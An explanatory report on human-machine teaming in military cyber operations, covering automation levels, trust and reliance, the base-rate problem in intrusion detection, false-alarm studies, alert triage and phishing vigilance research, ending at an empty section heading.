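# Human-machine teaming in military cyber operations: how interaction design affects trust and error

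## What military cyber operators do, and how human factors research describes their work with machines

Military cyber operations are the work armed forces do on and through computer networks. Much of it is defence, which means finding intruders in the forces' own networks and removing them. The rest is intelligence work, which monitors other states and groups, and offensive work, which breaks into or disrupts an opponent's systems. All of it depends on software, because a large network produces far more records in a day than any staff could read.

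"Human-machine teaming" usually means arrangements in which people and software share such work. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021), in *Trusted Partners*, describe the US military's vision of intelligent machines that serve human operators as partners and not only as tools. Whether that works depends a good deal on small design choices, such as whether a tool shows its evidence or what happens when the operator does nothing. Human factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, has terms for these choices. Most of the terms come from cockpits and control rooms, and they only partly fit computer networks.

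### One shift

A security operations centre is a permanent team that watches a network, examines alerts and responds to intrusions. In the US forces, a cyber protection team goes to a network, often one run by someone else, to look for intruders and help remove them. Protection teams also hunt without waiting for an alert, but otherwise both kinds of team work in much the same order. *Simulation of workflow and threat characteristics for cyber security incident response teams*, by Reed, Abbott and colleagues, describes that order for large organisations generally. Detection software raises an alert, then staff review it, investigate, assess the threat and start a response.

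In an invented example, analysts starting a night shift inherit the day crew's open cases and a queue of several hundred alerts. One analyst works through the queue, spending about a minute on each alert. The first is a security scan that the network's own staff run every week, so the analyst closes it. Another concerns a laptop that has contacted an address from a recent intelligence report, so the analyst passes it to an investigator. The investigator pulls the login records and the list of running programs, then calls the local administrator to ask whether the laptop's owner is travelling. The owner is asleep at home, and someone else is using the owner's password to copy files. Much of this work depends on local knowledge, because activity that looks odd on one network can be routine on another.

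The investigator wants to cut the laptop off from the network but usually lacks the authority, so an officer responsible for the network decides. The decision can be difficult because the laptop may belong to a logistics cell that is in the middle of moving fuel. Cutting it off also alerts the intruder, who may have other footholds that nobody has found yet.

Researchers have observed this work directly, but not recently. D'Amico, Whitley and colleagues interviewed and observed 41 analysts in seven organisations within the US Department of Defense and industry for *Achieving cyber defense situational awareness* (2005), which charted the analysts' workflow and decisions. *The real work of computer network defense analysts* (D'Amico and Whitley, 2008) described the daily tasks, data sources and difficulties of Defense Department analysts. Both studies are a better guide to the order of the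 work than to its current pace or tools.

Intelligence analysts produce judgements, such as which group is behind a series of intrusions, and may spend weeks on evidence that never settles the question. Offensive operators try to avoid triggering alerts, and a tool that misleads them can expose the operation or damage a system outside the targets their orders allow.

### Stages and levels of automation

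An operations centre has no single level of automation, because software may do nearly all of one part of the job and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered designers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides work into four stages, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A cyber tool can automate work at any of these stages.

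| Stage | Example of a cyber tool | With little automation | With much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Network sensor | Stores traffic for an analyst to search | Selects what to keep and discards the rest |
| Analysing it | Intrusion detection system | Marks records that match a known attack | Combines many records into one risk score |
| Choosing an action | Triage assistant | Lists possible verdicts and responses | Presents one verdict |
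| Carrying it out | Response software on each computer | Isolates a computer when an operator orders it | Isolates the computer at once and reports afterwards |

For the two later stages, engineers commonly use a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in the 1970s. At level 1 the person works without help. At level 2 the computer offers all the options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object and then acts. At level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it reports only if its own rules call for it. At level 10 it acts without involving anyone.

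A human is "in the loop" when the system cannot act until a person approves, which is level 5 or lower. A human is "on the loop" when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, which is level 6, or level 7 if the person can still halt or undo what the system has begun. An operator who is busy elsewhere leaves a real attack running at level 5 but lets a mistaken response go through at level 6.

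An officer may have to approve every isolation by hand, yet see only the records that a highly automated sensor kept and the score that a highly automated detector computed. Approval then gives the officer less control than it seems to, because the officer has hardly any part in forming the picture behind the action. This is one reason to take seriously the warning by Parasuraman and colleagues that automation changes human activity and does not simply replace it.

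### Hits, false alarms and precision

Detection research describes a detector with a few ratios. Suppose that a network produces 100,000 events in a shift, that 100 of them belong to attacks, and that the detection software sorts them like this (the counts are invented):

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

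The hit rate is the share of real attacks that the software reports, here 90 out of 100, or 90 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it reports as attacks, here 999 out of 99,900, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of reported events that really are attacks, here only 90 out of 1,089, or a little over 8 percent. The analyst working through the queue therefore sees about eleven harmless alerts for each real one.

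The gap comes from the rarity of attacks. If *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, then

precision = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the shift has 10 attacks instead of 100, the same software's precision falls below 1 percent. Some papers use "false alarm rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false, which makes the same detector look about ninety times worse. In the 100-attack case, that share is 999 out of 1,089, or about 92 percent.

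The same ratios apply to the analyst, who acts as a second detector after the software. If the analyst recognises 80 percent of the real alerts and wrongly passes on 5 percent of the false ones, the investigator receives 72 real cases and about 50 false ones. Precision rises from 8 percent to 59 percent, but the combined hit rate of the software and analyst falls from 90 percent to 72 percent. Nobody on the shift can see that hit rate, because the missed attacks are among the closed alerts and the events that never raised an alert.

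### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes an operator's trust in a tool from their reliance on it. The paper defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting the tool's output, checking it or ignoring it. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often don't. An analyst may trust a triage assistant but ignore it because opening it takes longer than reading the alert. Another may doubt the assistant but accept its verdicts because there are 300 alerts left and only an hour to review them.

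Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and functional specificity. Resolution is how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability changes trust only slightly. Functional specificity is how far trust attaches to particular functions instead of the whole system. An analyst with high specificity might trust a tool on known malware but doubt it on stolen passwords, which would be appropriate for many real tools.

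The standard terms for inappropriate reliance on automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is relying on automation too much, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting it when it would have helped. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Both misuse and disuse are common, according to Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory. A commander therefore can't fix the problem by telling everyone to trust the machine more, or by telling everyone to trust it less.

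Automation bias is a form of misuse in which the operator relies on the system's output instead of searching for evidence. It produces errors of commission, where the operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Konaev and colleagues use the term more loosely, for too much trust in general, but they distinguish the same two kinds of error. They cite a flight simulator experiment in which every pilot shut down an engine in response to a false fire alert.

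Complacency means checking a system less than its reliability warrants, even if no error is visible. If a triage assistant wrongly closes one alert in twenty and the analyst never reopens any, the analyst is complacent even in a week when every closed alert was harmless. Experience does not reliably prevent complacency. Konaev and colleagues cite earlier research showing that skilled pilots and air traffic controllers are also worse at detecting malfunctions under automation than under manual control.

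Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of what is going on. Human factors researchers usually divide it into noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what comes next. An operator who mostly watches a machine work tends to lose situation awareness, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. This causes trouble when the machine fails and the operator has to take over. In a cyber unit, for example, an analyst might learn that the response software has stopped but not know which computers it isolated overnight or why.

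### Seventeen aviators and their questionnaires

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, and many studies do. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, checked people's answers against their behaviour in a study of 17 active-duty Army aviators at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. The aviators averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours each. Each completed four runs of about five minutes on a desktop simulation that involved four simultaneous tasks: watching system gauges, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources.

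Automation was available for every job. An aviator could switch it on unprompted, which the researchers counted as delegation, or after an on-screen prompt, which they counted as compliance. They measured reliance as the total time the automation was running. They set the automation to be right about 70 percent of the time in two runs and 90 percent in the other two. Before the runs, the aviators filled in a questionnaire on their general tendency to trust technology, and after each run they filled in another on their trust in this system.

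Aviators who scored higher on a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology also reported more trust in this system on a second questionnaire, but neither score predicted delegation, compliance or reliance. Delegation depended more on the task. In 68 runs, the aviators delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and gauge monitoring 24 times. Compliance with prompts rose with workload. Task scores were higher when the automation was on for longer, but the aviators did not report a lighter workload, perhaps because they kept watching the automation.

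The study found no link between stated trust and use, but it had only 17 participants. With a sample that small, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to pass the usual test of significance, so the study could have missed a modest link. The results better support the narrower conclusion that trust questionnaires shouldn't be used to forecast what operators will do under load. The participants were military professionals, which is uncommon in this field, but they were flying a simulation, not defending a network.

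The aviators also used the automation about as much at 70 percent reliability as at 90, which bears on calibration. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough. Five minutes may also be too short to notice the difference. A questionnaire alone would not have shown this mismatch between use and reliability.

If people accept prompts more often when they are overloaded, a high acceptance rate in behaviour logs may reflect fatigue more than trust. To find out whether its analysts rely on a tool sensibly, a cyber unit needs to record what they accept, what they check and how busy they are, and compare this with how often the tool was right.

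### Tools and teammates

*Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey with co-authors from the Army Research Laboratory, defines teaming as a partnership in which people and machines pursue a shared objective through interaction and communication. For teaming with autonomous agents, it adds interdependence and distinct roles. By this definition, an analyst who searches a log database is using a tool, not working with a teammate. In the laptop case, a software teammate would work on the same investigation as the analyst, examining the file server while the analyst examined the laptop. It would report findings that changed the assessment of the incident and accept correction when the analyst knew better.

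Some researchers doubt that much software can be called a teammate. In 2021 Konaev and colleagues judged that intelligent systems were still largely tools rather than true teammates. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, treated being a team player as something designers had yet to achieve. Communication has advanced the most since then, now that operators can instruct some systems in ordinary language and get answers the same way. Shared goals are harder to achieve because a program has no stake in the mission beyond the objective somebody gave it.

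Lee and See note that people respond socially to technology, so calling a program a teammate may also raise trust in it without making it more accurate. The word does give designers a demanding target, and it directs attention to handovers and messages between person and machine, which a specification for a tool can easily leave out. But an operator learns more from a description of the system's stage and level of automation, with a note of who can stop it, than from the label.

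### Where cyber work differs

A cyber analyst who closes an alert may never learn whether it was real, whereas a pilot who obeys a false fire warning finds out soon after landing. If the intruder is careful, a wrong dismissal looks the same as a right one for months, perhaps permanently. This undermines the usual way people calibrate trust, which is to use a system and see how it performs. The computer could score the aviators' task, but an analyst can build up years of confidence in a tool, or in their own judgement, on cases that nobody checked.

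The opponent also adapts. Unlike an engine fault, an intruder can buy the same detection product, test an attack against it and adjust until no alert appears. An intruder can also set off harmless alerts on purpose to hide a real one. Konaev and colleagues point out that machine learning systems are vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, and that a military setting increases the risk. A reliability figure from last year's test therefore reflects how the tool performed against last year's attacks. An operator whose trust matched the tool's reliability then can trust it too much months later, even if neither the tool nor the operator has changed.

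The case for moving from level 5 to level 6 or 7 is speed. Malicious software can copy itself across a network in the time an investigator needs to phone an administrator, and a response that waits for an officer's approval may arrive after the damage. The case is stronger when the attacker automates too. However, an operator on the loop has only seconds to judge a response, using whatever information the software supplies, or else must let it run. Faster defensive software, including the AI agents that US Army Cyber Command has adopted, does not give the person checking it any more time.

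## Intrusion alerts that are mostly false

An intrusion detection system that only raises alerts automates little, because a person still decides what each alert means and what to do about it. But the system's settings determine how that person spends the day, and on most networks that means checking harmless alerts. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) uses one formula and some rough estimates to show why this happens even with a very good detector.

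### Twenty malicious records in a million

Axelsson imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably has other duties. Its computers write about 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each touching about ten records, so 20 of the million records are malicious. If the detector flags 70 percent of those, what is the chance that a given alert is real?

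Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / P(alert).

An alert can come from a malicious record or a harmless one. With *p*, *h* and *f* again standing for the share of attacks, the hit rate and the false alarm rate, P(alert) is therefore *hp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives the precision formula from the previous section. The same result is easier to read as a ratio:

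real alerts / false alerts = (*h* / *f*) × (*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The last factor is the base rate, which no detector can change. Here it is 20 to 999,980, or about 1 to 50,000, so the hit rate has to be 50,000 times the false alarm rate for even half of the alerts to be real.

With a false alarm rate of 0.00001, the detector produces about 14 real alerts and 10 false ones a day, so 58 percent of its alerts are real. At a rate of 0.001, it produces about 1,000 false alerts alongside the same 14 real ones, and the share of real alerts drops to 1.4 percent. At the lower false alarm rate, catching every malicious record would raise that share only from 58 to 67 percent, whereas halving the false alarm rate would raise it to 74 percent. Axelsson therefore called the false alarm rate the limiting factor. He doubted that any detector could reach a rate of 0.00001 and still catch half of the attacks.

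When this detector raises no alert, the record is harmless more than 99.999 percent of the time. But a detector that never raised an alert would classify 99.998 percent of records correctly, so a vendor's claim of overall accuracy means very little.

Axelsson acknowledged that the inputs were guesses, and the number of alerts also depends on what counts as an event. He grouped the records in tens, which gives 100,000 events a day and 100 false alerts at the false-alarm rate of 0.001. This cuts the officer's workload to a tenth, but the argument still holds because at best about 2 percent of the alerts are real.

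Axelsson also believed that low precision would quickly lead the officer to ignore every alert, even if there were few enough to check them all. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people respond less often, or more slowly, to warnings from a system that has often been wrong. Axelsson noted the old advice to defeat an electronic alarm in the daytime, when false alarms have made the guards lax, which suggests that burglars have long known about the effect. But the arithmetic can't show how people will behave, and he left the question of how much precision an officer needs to later research.

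### Students and impossible journeys

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested how false alerts affect the people who judge them. The "false alarm rate" in the title is the share of alerts that are false. The experiment used "impossible travel" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. Logins from Seattle and Moscow within two hours, both through ordinary home or office providers, set off a real alert. Logins from Miami and London within an hour were harmless if the Miami login came over a mobile network, because a phone abroad may still connect through its home country.

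Fifty-two people took part at the University of North Carolina Wilmington in 2019, and the researchers discarded the data of one who failed an attention check. In his master's thesis on the same sessions, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden (2019) reports that 41 of the 52 came from two university courses. He classed 38 as novices and found only two with experience in cyber security. Nobody was recruited from a military unit, though Layman and Roden point out that real centres also have beginners look at alerts first.

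Each participant practised on five alerts and then judged 50 more. They had a guide to typical travel times and risky locations, and could escalate each alert to a senior analyst or dismiss it. One group saw 25 real and 25 harmless alerts, while the other saw 7 real and 43 harmless ones, so 86 percent of its alerts were false. Nobody told participants what proportion of alerts were false or whether their answers were right.

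| | 50% of alerts false (25 people) | 86% of alerts false (26 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate, median | 83% | 86% |
| Hit rate, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision, median | 80% | 33% |
| Precision, mean | 80% | 42% |
| Time on task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Alerts judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |

The differences in precision and time, but not in hit rate, were statistically significant. Layman and Roden suggest that the second group saw too few real alerts to learn to recognize them, or preferred to be cautious. One participant reported escalating many alerts that didn't seem to need it, to avoid missing a threat.

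But precision falls with the share of real alerts even if the analyst's judgment does not change. An analyst might escalate 80 percent of real alerts and 20 percent of harmless ones. That analyst would escalate 20 real alerts and 5 harmless ones from the first queue, a precision of 80 percent. The second queue would lead to an average of 5.6 real and 8.6 harmless escalations, and precision would be about 39 percent.

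Based on the means in the table, the first group escalated about 28 percent of its harmless alerts and the second about 23 percent. The second group escalated more harmless alerts in total, about ten per person against seven, but each member had 43 to judge instead of 25. If they had judged alerts as the first group did, their precision would have been about 31 percent, and they did slightly better than that. The fall in precision is therefore not evidence that a queue full of false alerts made people worse at telling real alerts from harmless ones.

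The hit rates are less reliable than they look. With only seven real alerts, each miss lowers a participant's hit rate by 14 percentage points. The answer key also seems to have changed. In his thesis, Roden counted only two real alerts in the second queue and reported a hit rate of 98 percent, against 84 percent in the first group. He concluded that attacks stood out better against a harmless background. In the later paper, the count was seven and the order of the means reversed. Because the result depends on how the researchers label a handful of alerts, it can't establish whether false alerts make analysts miss attacks.

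Time on task is the measure most likely to reflect a real change in behaviour. The second group averaged 21.4 seconds per alert and the first group 15.6, which fits earlier findings that people check more when a system is unreliable. But harmless alerts may simply take longer, because the analyst has to find the innocent explanation. If a harmless alert took about 24 seconds and a real one about 8 in both groups, the groups' different mixes of alerts would account for the whole gap. Layman and Roden say that decision times still need to be compared.

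The paper describes the allocation to groups as random, but Roden's thesis says that he put all 20 students from one class into the first group by mistake. People who had volunteered individually were slower, averaging nearly 24 minutes compared with under 17 for all participants, and most of them were in the second group.

The experiment provides little evidence about the cry-wolf effect, because people would have to learn it from experience, and these participants worked for about fifteen minutes with no feedback and no penalty for mistakes. The evidence for the effect comes mostly from other kinds of alarm. In the experiments that Layman and Roden review, people who knew that an alarm was right 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time obeyed it about that often. When they couldn't check the alarms, they drifted towards obeying all of them or none. Analysts can usually check an alert in some way,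 so the evidence attached to it may matter as much as the system's record.

A cyber unit supervisor who compares two shifts by the precision of what they escalate may be faulting one of them for having seen fewer real attacks. A fairer test would mix in alerts with known answers and measure hit rate and false alarm rate separately.

### What analysts call false

For *99% False Positives*, the Oxford researchers Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, one of them in the defence sector. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently report events that are not security events. The figure in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives", and added that the team still has to look at them. Another respondent said that 50 of every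 200 alerts were legitimate.

In the interviews, "false" covered both false alarms in the strict sense, where the detector makes a mistake, and benign triggers, where an alert correctly matches its rule but the activity has a legitimate explanation. One analyst described a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java, a common software platform. The rule always identifies them correctly, but many companies knowingly run old versions, so it produces a flood of alerts that nobody acts on. The same analyst had a customer who sells a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that an attacker can use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert. The centre could not switch the rule off, because a real attack would set off the same alert.

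According to the analysts, most of their false alerts were benign triggers. Better detection algorithms won't remove these, because recognising them requires knowledge of the organisation. In one centre, a sudden flood of unusual traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about, even though the networking team sat next to them. Secrecy makes this worse. An analyst who served government customers explained that a network diagram may be classified above an analyst's clearance. A military protection team arriving at an unfamiliar base could easily have the same problem.

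The distinction also affects how analysts should trust the tool. Someone who has closed 300 Java alerts has learned that the rule detects old Java reliably and that its alerts are seldom worth an hour's work. If they conclude that the whole system is unreliable, they may dismiss a good alert from another rule. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that such mistrust may have played a part in the theft of card data from the retailer Target in 2013. A new tool detected the malware and a team in Bangalore passed the alert to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also disabled a function that could have deleted the malware automatically. Outsiders cannot tell whether earlier false alerts caused the inaction. Alahmadi and colleagues also report that most centres avoid automated responses for lack of trust. Avoiding them is disuse in Parasuraman and Riley's sense, though it may be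 sensible where a wrong response would shut down a working system.

The best measurement of alert load comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, a research centre that also runs some government and military applications. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed about 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022. The centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and had a security staff of nine. Reading 24,000 alerts at a minute each would take 400 hours. Since 2020, software has handled some alerts automatically, for example by blocking an address.

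Only 0.01 percent of the alerts were related to successful attacks. Benign triggers made up 49 percent, and at least 27 percent were failed attempts. A failed attempt is hostile but leaves nothing to repair, so whether the alert counts as false depends on what the unit wants to know. A military unit may well want to know about failed attempts, since they show who is probing the network and how. The Illinois network is unusually open to outside users, which encourages attempts, so a closed military network would probably have a different mix of alerts.

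Recent commercial figures look milder. The security firm Arctic Wolf put the share of false alerts at 71 percent across more than 10,000 customer environments from May 2024 to April 2025, SC Media reported. At Sophos, another security firm, analysts judged about 13 percent of 1.2 million alerts over six months worth investigating, according to *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025). These numbers don't show that detection has improved since Axelsson. The share of false alerts can't be interpreted without knowing the stage at which it was measured, and Sophos counted only after removing duplicates and applying filtering rules. Both firms also sell monitoring.

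### An administrator who filtered well

An experiment at the Swedish Defence Research Agency suggests that the person judging alerts can reduce errors. *Intrusion detection and the role of the system administrator* (Sommestad and Hunstad, 2013) compared the raw output of an intrusion detection system with the output of a system administrator who used it, during four days of staged attacks on five computer networks. The administrator significantly raised the share of alerts that corresponded to attacks, without significantly lowering the probability of detecting an attack.

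Someone who discarded half of the alerts at random would lose about half of the real ones, and precision would stay about the same. Precision can rise only if the person knows something that the detector does not use. Sommestad and Hunstad interviewed the administrator about the kinds of expertise involved. Knowledge of the local network is likely to be one of them. In an earlier experiment that Layman and Roden cite, general expertise helped people detect attacks, but knowledge of the particular network improved the accuracy of their decisions more.

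The Swedish result is closer to military work than the student experiment because it used real attacks on whole networks instead of invented log entries. But it concerns one administrator's performance, and a drop in detection too small to reach significance in a four-day trial could still matter over a year. Simulated users also typically follow the rules, according to *Benign User Activities that Trigger False Positives in Intrusion Detection Systems*, a survey of experts involving the same agency. Real employees mistype passwords and install things they shouldn't, so an administrator who copes well in an exercise may find the alerts at work harder to sort.

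### Thresholds, groups and grades

Most detectors score events and raise an alert when a score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alerts. If catching an attack saves *M* and checking an alert costs *C*, an alert is worth checking whenever the chance that it is real exceeds *C*/*M*. If *M* is a thousand times *C*, any chance above 0.1 percent is enough. A threshold that produces almost entirely false alerts can therefore be the right one. Roden, who worked as a security analyst, defended the industry's preference for catching attacks even when it leads to false alerts.

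This reasoning assumes that someone has time to check the alerts. Suppose that Axelsson's site can choose between the strict detector, with its 14 real and 10 false alerts, and a looser setting with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false alarm rate of 0.001. The looser setting gives 18 real alerts and 1,000 false ones. The four extra real alerts therefore come with 990 extra false ones, which would take more than 16 hours to read at a minute each. The extra real alerts may not reveal a new intrusion, because the day's two intrusions account for all 20 intrusion records and the strict detector has probably flagged some from both. The strict setting is better if the site has only one officer, though a centre with a night shift might choose the looser one.

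In practice, workload often decides how strict detection rules are. For *Alert Alchemy*, Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (2023) interviewed 17 professionals who write or revise these rules, some of them at government agencies. Teams judged a rule mostly by how many alerts, and how many false ones, it produced in use. They had hardly any feedback about attacks that the rules missed. A team will tend to tighten its rules, because complaints about false alerts arrive every day, while a missed attack may never be discovered. Analysts who work for outside customers feel the opposite pressure. Some told Alahmadi and colleagues that they escalate nearly everything suspicious because they fear fines or looking incompetent. The same organisation can therefore have rules that are too strict and analysts who escalate too much.

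A more specific rule can sometimes reduce false alerts without missing attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) treats vague rules as a major source of unnecessary work, which alert-sorting tools address only after the alerts exist. A rule that looks for a database command only where a database would receive it should ignore harmless text that resembles one and still catch the attack. However, a narrow rule may miss a variant that its author did not foresee.

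A second threshold can close alerts before anyone sees them. The system that Turcotte and colleagues built at Sophos scores each alert by how analysts recently treated similar ones, such as those involving the same user account. It closes alerts with low enough scores and ranks the rest for review. Over six months, it cut the number of alerts shown to analysts by 61 percent, with a reported false negative rate of 1.36 percent. On the usual definition, that means it closed about one in 74 of the alerts that deserved attention. But the system learned what deserved attention from the analysts' own decisions, so if they habitually dismissed a type of attack, closing those alerts would count as correct. Once the system closes a type of alert automatically, analysts also stop making the decisions that could correct the system.

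Grouping puts related alerts into one case. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a database server at the Illinois centre and used it to attack other machines. The intrusion produced about 1,100 alerts, nearly all from repeated login attempts. An analyst is much better off seeing these as one case than as separate alerts. At Sophos, grouping reduced about 162,000 investigated alerts to some 30,000 investigations.

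Grouping alerts into cases always reduces the count, but it doesn't always improve precision. If harmless alerts come in large bunches, as they do when a weekly security scan sets off hundreds at once, grouping removes more false items than real ones. If the attack produces the bunches instead, grouping turns a thousand true alerts into a single true case among many false ones. Wrongly dismissing a case also dismisses every alert in it, so if an intruder's activity is grouped with the weekly scan, one wrong decision misses all of that activity.

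The remaining choice is whether to show the operator how likely an alert is to be real. With the two settings in the example above, the site could mark the 24 alerts that pass the strict threshold as "likely" and the other 994 as "possible". About 58 percent of the "likely" alerts and 0.4 percent of the "possible" ones are real. Without these labels, the officer would see 1,018 identical alerts, fewer than 2 percent of them real, and would have to find the real ones unaided.

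Many tools already show a severity rating, but severity usually describes how bad the event would be if it were real, not how likely it is to be real. Operators do seem willing to use a graded likelihood. The students in Wilmington saw a percentage for the chance that a user had connected through a virtual private network, which makes a person appear to be somewhere else. They named it second only to travel time among the most useful information, though that doesn't prove it made them more accurate. If experience with other alarms is a guide, people will match their effort to the grade, and on a busy day nobody will open the 994 "possible" alerts. The site will then in effect be using the strict threshold, while its records still list the other four real alerts as detected.

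## Rare attacks that get past a good filter

When an email filter stops most malicious messages, nearly everything that reaches staff is safe. This makes the remaining attacks harder to find, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested this effect on phishing emails, which try to trick people into opening a malicious file or giving away a password.

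### Three hundred emails

Participants did simulated clerical work with messages that contained sensitive personal information. Each handled 300 emails, of which 20 percent were attacks for one group, 5 percent for another and 1 percent for the last (60, 15 or 3 attacks per person). *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) reports that the participants were 30 undergraduates who had received brief training with examples of both phishing and legitimate emails. They could download attachments, reply with attachments of their own or report an email as suspicious. They knew the study was about phishing but not how many attacks to expect. *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post by the security firm Kaspersky, reports 33 students instead of 30.

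Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 percent rate. Across the three rates, accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate:

accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of emails that are attacks, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. On such a curve, each halving of the rate costs the same amount of accuracy, so going from 20 to 5 percent does as much harm as going from 5 to 1.25 percent. The curve can't continue forever, because it would eventually predict an accuracy below zero, and three rates can't show where it levels off.

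It is more certain that people miss more attacks when attacks are rarer than how steeply misses rise. If the groups were equal in size, the 1 percent group had about ten people, who faced about 30 attacks between them. But the same pattern appears in other tasks. In a 2005 laboratory version of baggage screening, people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when about a hundredth did. The miss rate rose by 13 or 14 percentage points for each tenfold drop in prevalence. For email, Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, concluded from their own experiments that low phishing prevalence and a high email load can both influence how people classify messages. Their participants detected phishing at close to chance level throughout and were overconfident about it.

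Kaspersky's post credits Sawyer and Hancock with the idea that anti-phishing software makes people less vigilant by making the system seem safe. That would be complacency caused by trust in the filter. Seeing few attacks could also produce the effect, and comparing groups with different attack rates can't show which explanation is right.

### Reluctance, confusion and fatigue

An operator who misses more attacks may have become less willing to report anything, or less able to tell attacks from harmless messages. Signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, separates the two by looking at false alarms as well as hits. It measures the ability to discriminate as

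*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate),

where *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. In this invented example, the operator's hit rate falls from 80 to 40 percent in both of the lower rows:

| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks common | 80% | 20% | 1.7 |
| Attacks rare, operator less willing to report | 40% | 2.6% | 1.7 |
| Attacks rare, operator less able to discriminate | 40% | 20% | 0.6 |

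The reluctant operator knows as much as before but demands more evidence of an attack. That can be reasonable, since a slightly odd email is more likely to be innocent when attacks are rare. It becomes a problem when a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary check.

Medical evidence suggests that people miss rare targets mainly because they become more reluctant to report them. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that non-experts and radiologists both miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. A higher success rate for phishing attacks does not by itself show whether Sawyer and Hancock's students became more reluctant to report attacks or worse at recognizing them.

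Performance also declines the longer a person keeps watch, however common the targets are. After radar operators missed submarines, Norman Mackworth studied this decline in the 1940s by having people watch a clock hand for occasional jumps. Montañez, Golob and Xu (2020), in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks*, note that laboratory studies of the decline usually last 30 to 60 minutes, and that its size in a busy office is still unknown.

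An experiment at the US Air Force Research Laboratory measured both effects at once. Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016), in *Cyber Vigilance*, had 24 volunteers watch a scrolling list of network addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. The volunteers pressed a key whenever the newest entry matched one already in its column. Matches appeared in 5 or 20 percent of updates, and the list updated 8 or 16 times a minute. Six people worked under each combination, with these average hit rates:

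| | 8 updates a minute | 16 updates a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Matches in 5% of updates | 89% | 56% |
| Matches in 20% of updates | 89% | 77% |

Overall, volunteers caught 72 percent of matches at the low rate and 83 percent at the high rate. In the table, rarity seems to have lowered hit rates only when people were also short of time, though this interaction narrowly missed statistical significance. Hit rates stayed near 80 percent for half an hour and then fell to 69 percent in the last ten minutes. The drop did not depend reliably on how rare the matches were, which is a reason to treat fatigue and rarity as separate problems.

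The experiment doesn't show whether the volunteers became less willing to respond or less able to recognise attacks, because they raised false alarms less than 1 percent of the time and the researchers did not analyse those false alarms further. Researchers also disagree about this question for long watches in general. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* describes recent work suggesting that a growing unwillingness to respond can look like a declining ability to tell signals from non-signals.

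### Testing the paradox

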